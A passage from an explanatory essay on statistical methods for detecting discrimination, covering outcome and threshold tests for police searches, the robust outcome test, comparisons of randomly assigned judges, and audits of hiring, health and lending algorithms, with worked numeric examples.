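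Engel goes further and argues that nobody should use the outcome test to decide whether officers are profiling, because the available data cannot capture everything about a driver that prompted a search, so researchers cannot use them to determine why an officer made it. Engel thinks other statistical tests fail for the same reason, but accepts that a low hit rate for one group can help show a disparity. This is a strong objection to the Maryland study, which was designed to identify a motive, but it is less damaging to a disparate impact claim, which does not require one.

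### Comparing officers of different races

Anwar and Fang's alternative compares officers of different races, and it does not assume that drivers respond to searches. If officers are not prejudiced, the group that searches more readily should do so with drivers of every race. For example, if white troopers search a larger share of white drivers than Black troopers do, they should also search a larger share of Black drivers. Their hit rates should be lower for both groups of drivers, because they are searching on weaker suspicion. If white troopers search a larger share of Black drivers than Black troopers do, but a smaller share of white drivers, at least one group of troopers is treating the races differently.

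The test uses only the order of the officers. The drivers' risks can be distributed in any way, because the test never compares the hit rates for Black and white drivers.

Anwar and Fang had records of 906,339 stops and 8,976 searches by the Florida Highway Patrol between January 2000 and November 2001. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of stopped drivers whom troopers searched, and the second is the hit rate.

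| Drivers | White troopers | Hispanic troopers | Black troopers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.96%; 24.3% | 0.76%; 26.0% | 0.27%; 39.4% |
| Black | 1.74%; 19.9% | 1.21%; 20.8% | 0.35%; 26.0% |
| Hispanic | 1.61%; 8.5% | 0.99%; 14.3% | 0.28%; 21.0% |

White troopers searched most often and Black troopers least often, whatever the driver's race. Their hit rates ran in the opposite order, as they should if the model is correct. Anwar and Fang therefore found no evidence that one group of troopers was more prejudiced than another. The test used in Maryland would have indicated prejudice here, because the overall hit rates were 25.1% for white drivers, 20.9% for Black drivers and 11.5% for Hispanic drivers.

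The test needs troopers of every race to face similar drivers. In Florida, Black, white and Hispanic troopers worked in different areas and at different hours, so Anwar and Fang repeatedly drew samples of troopers in which each race had the same mix of postings. They also had to assume that a driver shows the same signs of guilt to a Black trooper as to a white one. They think this is realistic on a highway, but less so on city streets, where residents may be more willing to share information with officers of their own race.

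The test can miss a great deal of prejudice. Suppose white troopers search white drivers whose risk of carrying drugs is at least 20% and Black drivers whose risk is at least 10%, while Black troopers search drivers of either race only if the risk is at least 30%. The white troopers are prejudiced against Black drivers, but the test misses this because they search more drivers of both races than the Black troopers do, so the two groups' search rates rank in the same order whichever race the driver is. The test also cannot detect a prejudice that all the officers share. Mason applied a different test to Florida Highway Patrol data and found bias against Black men and Latino drivers among all groups of officers. This is consistent with Anwar and Fang's finding, because they tested only whether some groups were more prejudiced than others, and they say that some or all of the troopers may have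 been prejudiced.

A positive result is more informative. In data from Boston that Anwar and Fang re-examined, Black officers searched white motorists more often than white officers did, and white officers searched Black motorists more often than Black officers did. This reversal is evidence that at least one group of officers was prejudiced, but the test cannot identify which.

### Estimating the threshold itself

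A more ambitious approach is to estimate the search thresholds directly. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed the threshold test to do this in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. They assume that an officer looks at a driver, accurately estimates the chance of finding contraband, and searches if that chance is above a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department.

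For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns: the average risk among stopped drivers, the spread of those risks, and the threshold. The search rate is the share of stopped drivers above the threshold, and the hit rate is the average risk of those drivers. Police records supply only these two rates, which are not enough to determine the three unknowns.

Simoiu and colleagues show how serious this is with two hypothetical cases that would look identical in police records.

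| | Red group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Search rate in both cases | 71% | 64% |
| Hit rate in both cases | 39% | 44% |
| Threshold in the first case | 30% | 35% |
| Threshold in the second case | 30% | 25% |

In the first case, police discriminate against the red group. In the second, they discriminate against the blue group, even though they search a smaller share of its members and find contraband in a larger share of those searches. The blue group's risks are more spread out in the second case, so officers can easily tell who is innocent, which lowers the search rate, and who is guilty, which raises the hit rate. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same search and hit rates for each group.

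The threshold test gets round this with extra structure. It assumes that risks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the average risk and the spread in each department can be built from one term for the driver's race and one for the department:

average risk = logit⁻¹(φ_race + φ_department)

spread parameter = exp(λ_race + λ_department).

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. A larger spread parameter means risks are more tightly bunched. With four races and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates, but the two formulas cut the unknowns to 606. Simoiu and colleagues then fit the model with Bayesian methods, which start from loose guesses about each unknown and use data from other departments to inform the estimates for departments with few stops.

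They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops that North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments made between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |

By these estimates, police required about half as much suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers as to search white drivers. The three-point difference in hit rates between white and Black drivers does not show how large that gap is. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination, but the estimated search threshold is close to that for white drivers.

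In Raleigh, the results conflict more sharply. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband on 16% and 13% of those they searched. The hit rates alone would indicate discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test gives a cut-off of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which reverses the conclusion. According to the model, Black drivers in Raleigh included more people who were obviously likely to have contraband, and this raised their hit rate. Some independent evidence supports this. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time. A success rate so far above that of other searches is also hard to reconcile with the model of Knowles and colleagues, in which every kind of search should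 succeed equally often.

Simoiu and colleagues also argue that bias against white drivers in Raleigh would be inconsistent with earlier research on traffic stops. This is weaker support, since a test is meant to find out whether a department fits the usual pattern.

They checked the fitted model against the observed search and hit rates, and it reproduced them closely. This does not confirm the thresholds, because the red and blue cases fit the same rates equally well. The thresholds depend on the assumed curves and on the assumption that race and department combine in the same way across the state. Jung and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the threshold test, list this dependence as one of the test's two notable limitations. The other is that the test takes considerable statistical training to carry out or even understand.

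The model can also mislead when thresholds vary for reasons other than race. If officers search on weaker suspicion at night, and police stop Black drivers disproportionately at night, the model will estimate a lower threshold for Black drivers even if officers ignore race.

### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a much simpler correction called the robust outcome test. It uses only the raw decision rate and success rate for each group, with no control variables. They infer a double standard against a group only if two signs appear together, and they treat any other combination as inconclusive. For a benefit, the group must receive it less often and have better outcomes when it does. For a burden such as a search, the group must receive it more often and the searches must succeed less often.

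Lower approval rates and higher repayment rates for Black applicants can each suggest discrimination where there is none. Black applicants may get fewer loans because fewer of them are good risks, and those who get loans may repay more often because of inframarginality. Gaebler and Goel proved that, under one condition, the two signs cannot both be wrong.

The condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let r be a person's chance of a good outcome, given what the decision maker knew, and let f_B(r) and f_W(r) describe how common each value of r is among Black and white applicants. The ratio

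f_B(r) / f_W(r)

must either never fall or never rise as r increases. Put another way, imagine lining up all the applicants from the worst risk to the best. The Black share must change in only one direction along the line. If p is the Black share of all applicants, the share at each level of risk is

p × f_B(r) / [p × f_B(r) + (1 − p) × f_W(r)].

This rises when the ratio rises and falls when the ratio falls, so the two versions of the condition are equivalent.

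Suppose a bank has 100 white applicants, of whom 20 have a 50% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 90% chance. Of its 100 Black applicants, 50 have a 50% chance, 30 have a 70% chance and 20 have a 90% chance. The ratio of Black to white applicants falls as the chance of repaying rises, from 2.5 at 50% to 1 at 70% and 0.4 at 90%, so the condition holds. The bank lends to white applicants who have at least a 70% chance of repaying.

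| | White, 70% required | Black, 70% required | Black, 90% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Borrowers who repay | 82.5% | 78% | 90% |

If the bank also requires 70% from Black applicants, they get fewer loans but repay less often, and the test is inconclusive. If it requires 90% from them, they get fewer loans and repay more often, and the test correctly indicates a double standard.

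The proof starts from two consequences of the condition. At any common threshold, the group with the better average risk (the stronger group) has at least as large a share of members who qualify, and those members do at least as well on average as the other group's qualifying members.

Now suppose the bank's threshold for Black applicants is no higher than its threshold for white applicants.

1. If Black applicants are the stronger group, at least as large a share of them would qualify at the white threshold. A lower threshold can only add to that share. They cannot have the lower lending rate.
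2. If white applicants are the stronger group, Black borrowers would do no better than white borrowers at the white threshold. A lower threshold lets in weaker applicants and can only reduce their average. They cannot have the better repayment rate.

In each case one of the two signs is missing. If both are present, the bank must be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. The analyst does not need to know which group is stronger. Gaebler and Goel also extended the proof to decision makers who have no sharp cut-off but are more likely to say yes as the risk falls, provided they are similarly sensitive to risk in both groups.

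### Where the condition fails

The rule gives the wrong answer for the employer with 70 posts. This employer hired 20% of its Black applicants and 50% of its white applicants, and 95% of the Black workers and 60% of the white workers it hired would do well. The lower hiring rate and higher success rate for Black applicants both suggest that the employer held them to a higher standard, but it did not. The condition fails because the Black share of applicants is 100% at the bottom of the range, zero in the middle and 100% at the top.

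The outcome test can also mislead in less extreme cases. Gaebler and Goel give an example with smooth risk distributions, in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The bank accepts 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It accepts 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The second group appears to face a higher standard only because its risks are more spread out.

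The red and blue drivers are another example, since both signs point the wrong way in the second case. Simoiu and colleagues, including Goel, wrote that this case was not pathological and seemed quite ordinary. For instance, drivers who expect discrimination might look nervous even when innocent, which would make it harder to tell the innocent from the guilty in that group. Gaebler and Goel now describe the condition as relatively mild.

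They base this on data about online loans, law students' chances of passing the bar exam, defendants' risk of reoffending and police searches for contraband. In all four, the minority share of people changed roughly steadily with estimated risk. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of thresholds for each group. The robust test was almost always either correct or inconclusive, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that was being favoured. This is encouraging, but the researchers estimated the risks themselves, without everything the decision makers saw and often with outcomes only for the people chosen. If an officer can read one group's behaviour better than another's, the condition could fail in a way that such data would not reveal.

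### California, Florida and a machine-learning conference

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. The test indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

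In the Florida totals, troopers also searched a larger share of the Black drivers they stopped than of the white drivers (1.35% versus 0.81%), and found contraband less often when they searched Black drivers. Gaebler and Goel's robust test would therefore indicate discrimination where Anwar and Fang found no proof of it. The results differ because Anwar and Fang place no limit on how the risks of Black and white drivers can differ, and without such a limit, a lower hit rate does not prove a lower search threshold. In Maryland, where hit rates for Black and white drivers were almost equal, the robust test would be inconclusive.

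An inconclusive result does not rule out a double standard. Such a result is more likely when the groups' average risks are far apart, because a larger double standard is then needed to produce both signs. The test also does not measure the size of the double standard, and it relies on accurate outcome records.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) uses the test to study how ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, chooses papers. Senior reviewers called area chairs decide on submissions whose scores are close to the cut-off. Among 10,416 such papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than others with the same scores. If area chairs were holding these papers to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should have turned out better. The study compared citations and several other outcomes, including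 what later happened to rejected papers, which are public. None of the 27 outcome comparisons provided reliable evidence of a higher standard.

The gap in acceptance was still suspicious. Reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, but authors may post it online before review. The gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors could be identified from such postings and 0.2 points among the rest. One explanation is that area chairs treated a famous institution as a sign of quality. If they were right on average, this would be statistical discrimination, which outcome tests may not detect.

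The robust test also misses the invented employer's double standard, for the same reason as the ordinary outcome test. The employer hired a smaller share of its Black applicants, but its Black and white employees do equally well, so only the first sign is present and the result is inconclusive. The condition holds here, since every applicant has the same chance of doing the job well. Under the general version of Gaebler and Goel's definition, the diploma rule was a double standard because it gave Black applicants fewer favourable decisions than white applicants at the same level of risk.

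### Using judges assigned by chance

When cases reach decision makers at random, an analyst can measure outcomes at the margin without modelling the rest of the distribution. Suppose a court randomly assigns defendants to a strict judge and a lenient judge, each of whom sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge releases | 60 | 50 |
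| Of these, commit misconduct | 12 | 10 |
| Lenient judge releases | 70 | 60 |
| Of these, commit misconduct | 16 | 12 |
| Extra releases | 10 | 10 |
| Extra misconduct | 4 | 2 |
| Misconduct rate at the margin | 40% | 20% |

Both judges see the same mix of people, so the lenient judge's extra releases are the marginal cases, defendants whom the strict judge would have detained. Across both judges, about 22% of released white defendants and 20% of released Black defendants commit misconduct, so an ordinary outcome test would show little difference between the groups. Among the marginal cases, the rates are 40% for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants, which suggests that Black defendants had to pose a much lower risk to be released.

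The subtraction works only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If the two judges disagree about who is dangerous, the 10 extra releases are the number of people only the lenient judge would release minus the number only the strict judge would release, so the 40% is not the rate for any actual group of people.

David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used this approach in a 2018 study of bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia. They estimated that the rearrest rate was more than 20 percentage points higher for marginal white defendants than for marginal Black defendants, and concluded that the judges were biased against Black defendants. Gaebler and Goel call the method statistically compelling but note that it needs near-random assignment and records of what each decision maker did. Few employers or police forces could supply both.

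The economists Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy question whether a gap in misconduct rates at the margin proves racial bias, because judges may care about things other than misconduct. Suppose judges release parents of young children whose risk of misconduct is at most 40% and everyone else whose risk is at most 20%, regardless of race. If 80% of marginal white defendants and 20% of marginal Black defendants are parents of young children, the misconduct rates at the margin will be 36% and 24%. The gap would look like racial bias although the judges never considered race. Judges could also be biased without producing a gap, if some other consideration offset the bias. Night-time searches pose the same difficulty for the threshold test.

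Peter Hull defends a narrower reading of these tests. If judges predicted misconduct accurately and applied the same standard of risk to everyone, the marginal rates would be equal. A gap therefore rules out accurate statistical discrimination as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the judges disliked Black defendants, misjudged them or cared about something else that varied with race.

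The narrower reading seems right, and it may be enough for a disparate impact claim. A preference for releasing parents would be a neutral practice with an unequal effect, and the court would have to decide whether it was justified. The objection is more serious for a disparate treatment claim, because a judge who favours parents of every race has not acted because of race. An analyst could check this by comparing marginal parents of different races, but only if the records show who has children.

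Comparing decision makers can also show how much inframarginality matters in practice. Feigenberg and Miller (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, found that Texas troopers' search rates were unrelated to their hit rates. If troopers who search more drivers find contraband just as often per search, their additional, marginal searches must be about as productive as their average search. An ordinary comparison of hit rates is then less likely to mislead. An analyst who has records for individual officers, and can show that those officers deal with similar drivers, can make this check before choosing a more complex test.

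## Testing an algorithm whose inputs and rule can be inspected

Suppose the invented employer replaces its hiring managers with software. The program scores every applicant with a diploma as 1 and everyone else as 0, then randomly hires half of those who score 1. It hires the same mix of people as before, but an analyst can test it much more easily. The log contains every fact used in each score, so an unrecorded reference cannot explain a gap between groups. The threshold is in the code, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it from outcomes.

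The analyst can also run the program on people who never applied for the job it screens for. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had the hiring-software company pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Of the 939 people with usable results, even the least successful would have passed 52 models. Yet many applicants had failed the screening for every job they actually applied for.

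The code does not show whether the program predicts the right outcome or what its designers intended. If a person can overrule the program, that person may know things missing from the log, so omitted variables become a concern again.

### Traits, proxies and reasons

An analyst should ask separately whether the protected trait is an input, whether other inputs are proxies for it, and whether the designers chose those inputs because they are proxies.

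An analyst can check whether race is on the list of inputs. If it is, the analyst can change that field and rerun the file, which is a more exact version of swapping the name. Chien and colleagues list an EEOC case alleging that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, a rule that would have used both sex and age. Cen, Karthik and colleagues note in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) that some people would analyse any algorithm with a protected trait among its inputs as disparate treatment.

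The analyst can look for proxies by trying to predict the trait from the other inputs. At the invented employer, guessing that everyone with a diploma is white and everyone without one is Black would be right for 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants, or 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A diploma is therefore a weak proxy for race. Several weak proxies together can predict race quite reliably, so the analyst should test all the inputs together as well as one at a time. An input that tracks race may still be legitimate if it also predicts the outcome within each group, but the diploma does not predict the outcome within each group.

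The code would be the same whether the employer adopted the diploma rule to exclude Black applicants or out of habit, so an analyst has to look for the designers' reasons in design documents, messages, and records of what the designers knew about the rule's effects.

### Hiring by online games

Software can have unequal effects without using any obvious proxy for a protected trait. The pymetrics models scored job applicants on how they played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and the company tried to remove bias from each model. Bommasani and colleagues examined its recommendations on almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022.

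| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended, all positions together | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 100% | 97% | 91% | 90% |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Across all positions, every group is well above the four-fifths mark. The last row counts positions where the impact ratio was below 80% and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications, and 15% of Asian applicants', went to positions with adverse impact on their group. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

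Pooling results across models can hide these gaps because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose one model recommends 60% of its white applicants and 30% of its Black applicants, and another does the reverse with the same number of applicants from each group. Both groups' overall rates are then 45%, but an applicant for one job is not helped by the opposite bias in the model used for the other.

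About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the analysis left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their count of adverse impact too low. Their study also covers only the first part of a disparate impact claim. It did not measure whether people with higher scores did the jobs better, so it cannot show which gaps were unjustified.

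### Comparing outcomes at the same score

To judge justification, the analyst needs outcomes. The ordinary outcome test compares everyone who was chosen, which leads to the problem of inframarginality. With a model, the analyst can compare people who received the same score. The score is equally accurate for both groups if, at every score s,

average outcome of white people with score s = average outcome of Black people with score s.

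Statisticians call this calibration across groups. The marginal cases are the people whose scores are just above the threshold. The analyst never compares them with people who have very high scores, so it doesn't matter if one group has more of those high scorers.

Suppose a lender's software approves everyone who scores at least 600. Among borrowers with scores between 600 and 610, 93% of Black borrowers and 88% of white borrowers repay. The same cut-off therefore requires Black applicants to be better credit risks than white applicants. This is evidence of an unjustified disparate impact, even if the software does not use race.

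Ignoring race can even cause such a gap. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a model that predicts disease risk partly from family history, which is underreported more in some racial groups than in others. Without race as an input, the model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. It also made the score more accurate, but a test for disparate treatment would flag the explicit use of race.

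A useless score can pass this comparison. At the invented employer, applicants of every race have a 70% chance of doing the job well, whether their score is 0 or 1. The analyst should therefore also check that outcomes improve as the score rises.

### The health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known comparison of outcomes at equal scores. It studies a commercial program that health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Tools of this kind are applied to roughly 200 million Americans a year. At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for extra care, and doctors were prompted to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

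The program used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the later outcomes for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

| Patients with the same score | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the next year, median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
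| Cost in the next year, top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The score was about equally accurate at predicting cost for Black and white patients, but it understated how ill Black patients were, who had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Both results hold because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors.

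To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

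| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at identifying both expensive and sick patients, but changing the outcome they predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' discretion had a much smaller effect. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from each level of the original score.

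The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Predicting cost made some sense, because the care programme was partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and mainly prevent medical crises. Illness seems a better guide than total spending to which patients are at risk of those crises. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, because patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients, the count understated the disparity. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also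 showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so differences in diagnosis probably do not explain the finding.

### Why a biased outcome defeats the tests

Suppose treatment costs $2,500 a year per condition for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients. A care programme enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000, and its predictions are exactly right. White patients therefore need four conditions to qualify, while Black patients need five.

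| Test | Cost as the outcome | Number of conditions as the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of patients who just qualify | $10,000 in both groups | 4 conditions for white patients, 5 for Black patients |
| Enrolment of patients with equal need | No gap | With 4 conditions, all white patients and no Black patients |

The second row is the risk-adjusted regression comparison. The programme passes both tests when cost is the outcome, because cost understates Black patients' needs by exactly as much as the score does. More data would not help, and a more accurate model of cost would reproduce the same bias. The analyst can detect the bias only with a measure of need that does not share this error.

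Many outcomes could have this defect. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings, and police software that predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects where officers look. The pymetrics models were trained to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in the company's database, so they predicted resemblance to the existing staff. If an employer's past managers had turned away good Black applicants, the models could repeat those decisions.

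### Outcomes the decision hides

The hospital had records for patients whether or not they joined the care programme. Most decisions produce outcome data only for the people chosen, a problem known as selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal statement of this problem in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive examination that would show whether a quicker test was right.

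An analyst who uses only accepted cases can misjudge both accuracy and fairness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research that found this in credit algorithms evaluated on approved borrowers. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead uses a second model to predict the missing outcomes, then measures the disparity across everyone. Like the risk estimates in risk-adjusted regression, these predictions depend on the ignorability assumption.

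Another approach compares decision makers who differ, such as strict and lenient judges. Where no such comparison is possible, an analyst can ask experts to judge what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to see whether they would have recovered. It evaluates a model against real outcomes where these are known and against experts' judgements elsewhere. Using these judgements is better than leaving out the patients whose outcomes are unknown, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the original decisions.

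If the analyst knows each person's chance of being chosen, weighting is a good alternative. Each chosen person stands in for similar people who were not chosen:

estimated successes among all applicants = Σ (outcome / chance of being chosen),

where the sum covers the people chosen and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The invented employer's software hires each diploma holder with a probability of 0.5, so each of the 210 successful white employees counts twice. That gives 420 successes among the 600 white diploma holders, or 70%.

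Weighting also depends on ignorability, which software satisfies by design if it makes the whole decision from logged inputs. But weighting also requires that everyone have some chance of being chosen, and a fixed cut-off rules that out. Applicants without a diploma had no chance of being hired, so the formula would divide by zero.

The employer could fix this by letting the software hire one in 20 of the 1,100 applicants without diplomas, chosen at random. About 38 or 39 of those 55 people would do the job well, so the estimated success rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

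### A lottery as the alternative

If the invented employer removed the diploma from its software, the program would have no way to distinguish applicants and would fill the 450 jobs by lottery from all 2,000. About 225 of those hired would be white and 225 Black, and the impact ratio would rise from 50% to about 100%. Since every applicant has a 70% chance of doing the job well, the employer could expect 315 successful hires, the same as under the diploma rule. The lottery is therefore a less discriminatory alternative.

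The employer's original records cannot prove this, because about 248 of the people hired by lottery would have no diploma, and the records don't show how such people perform. The lottery would produce about 142 successes if they all failed and about 389 if they all succeeded. The trial with 55 random hires would narrow that range to roughly 285 to 345, which is much more useful to an employer deciding whether to drop the rule.

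### Testing whether a better rule exists

In more complicated cases, a less discriminatory alternative is not obvious, and the analyst has to test whether one exists. A rule is on what economists call the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule using the same inputs is at least as fair and at least as accurate for each group, and better in at least one of these respects. If the current rule is not on the frontier, a less discriminatory alternative exists in this technical sense.

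*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) turns this into a hypothesis test for data in which everyone's outcome is known. The null hypothesis is that no sufficiently large improvement is possible. The analyst uses one part of the data to find a promising alternative and the other part to test whether it beats the current rule. Using the same data for both would exaggerate the improvement, because the analyst would have picked the alternative for its good results on those data. Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that no such improvement is possible, since the sample may be small or the alternative badly chosen.

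*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) instead estimates where the frontier lies and tests whether the current rule is on it. It measures unfairness by the difference between the groups' error levels, whereas most disparate impact claims concern the gap in selection rates. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, allow different measures for accuracy and fairness, so an analyst can measure unfairness by selection rates. They also extend the approach to cases where some outcomes are missing.

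One of their results requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It applies when outcomes are yes-or-no, all wrong predictions count equally, and fairness is measured by the gap in selection rates between the two groups. The analyst fills in each missing outcome with whatever value would make the current rule correct. If another rule still makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap, it is better no matter what the missing outcomes were.

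Suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants of two types, P and Q. Its new software approves everyone of type P and rejects everyone of type Q, so it approves 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. Before the lender adopted the software, its loan officers lent to 80% of type Q applicants, and 90% of those borrowers repaid.

| Type Q applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
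| Total | 400 | 700 |
| Borrowed and repaid | 288 | 504 |
| Borrowed and defaulted | 32 | 56 |
| Got no loan, so counted as defaulters | 80 | 140 |
| Errors if the software rejects them all | 288 | 504 |
| Errors if the software approves them all | 112 | 196 |

Even on the assumption most favourable to the software, approving type Q would reduce errors in both groups and eliminate the gap in approvals. If the loan officers had lent to only 40% of type Q, approving type Q could have raised or lowered errors, depending on the missing outcomes.

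The main weakness of this result for lenders is that it treats a default and a missed good customer as equally costly. A default usually costs much more, so a lender might reasonably refuse a group in which 28% could default. The method also requires some recorded successes and failures for every type of applicant, so it can't be used on the invented employer's original records. Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical test for this version, but they offer one for cases where the recorded inputs account for whose outcomes are missing and everyone had some chance of selection.

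### How long to keep retraining

A company can also look for an alternative by training its model again. Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the order in which the program processes the data, so repeated runs can produce models that are equally accurate but select different people. The company can then use the one with the smallest disparity. Critics object that the search could continue indefinitely, because the next model might always be better.

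Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. The company first decides what accuracy it needs and discards models that fall short. It also states the cost of training one more model, c, and the value it places on reducing the disparity by one unit, b. It can stop when

expected reduction from one more model ≤ c / b.

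If training another model costs $500 and the company values a reduction of one percentage point at $25,000, it can stop retraining once the expected improvement is no more than 0.02 points. The company doesn't know the true expected improvement, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The company can use a low limit as evidence that further retraining would achieve little.

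On public credit and housing data, the gain from each extra model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10. This largely answers the objection that the search is endless, at least for models that take little compute to train. But the company still chooses b, the value it puts on reducing disparities, and can stop early by setting it low.

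The certificate also covers only the training procedure the company chose. Retraining the hospital's cost model with different random seeds would still have produced models that predict cost rather than illness. Hays and colleagues describe their procedure as one part of a larger search, which could also cover the choice of inputs and data. The health study suggests that a company should examine the outcome it predicts before it trains dozens of versions of the same model.

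People who challenge an algorithm rarely have the data or computing power for this kind of search. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates changes with a model's size and the amount of training data. A claimant could fit the formula using as few as seven small models, then estimate whether a better large model is possible. The claimant would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data its developer used. The formula still worked in simulations that violated some of its assumptions, but the simulations were small and used artificial data, so it needs testing on real systems.

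### What lenders do

Lenders have more experience with such testing than most companies. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors who work on fair-lending testing in the United States. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

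Lenders typically begin by rating a model's risk of discrimination. To guard against disparate treatment, they check its inputs for protected traits and close proxies. Some lenders sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists, banning red inputs and analyzing yellow ones further. For models that approve or price loans, lenders also test for disparate impact, which may involve comparing approval rates or average scores. Since lenders often don't collect data on race, many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

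One lender compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the groups' past default rates. If the predicted gap between groups was no larger than the historical gap, the lender considered the model low risk. This is a weaker check than comparing people with the same score, because errors for different members of a group can cancel out. Past defaults are also known only for people who got loans, and may partly reflect the terms they received. A borrower charged too much is more likely to default, and that default could then appear to justify charging a high price again.

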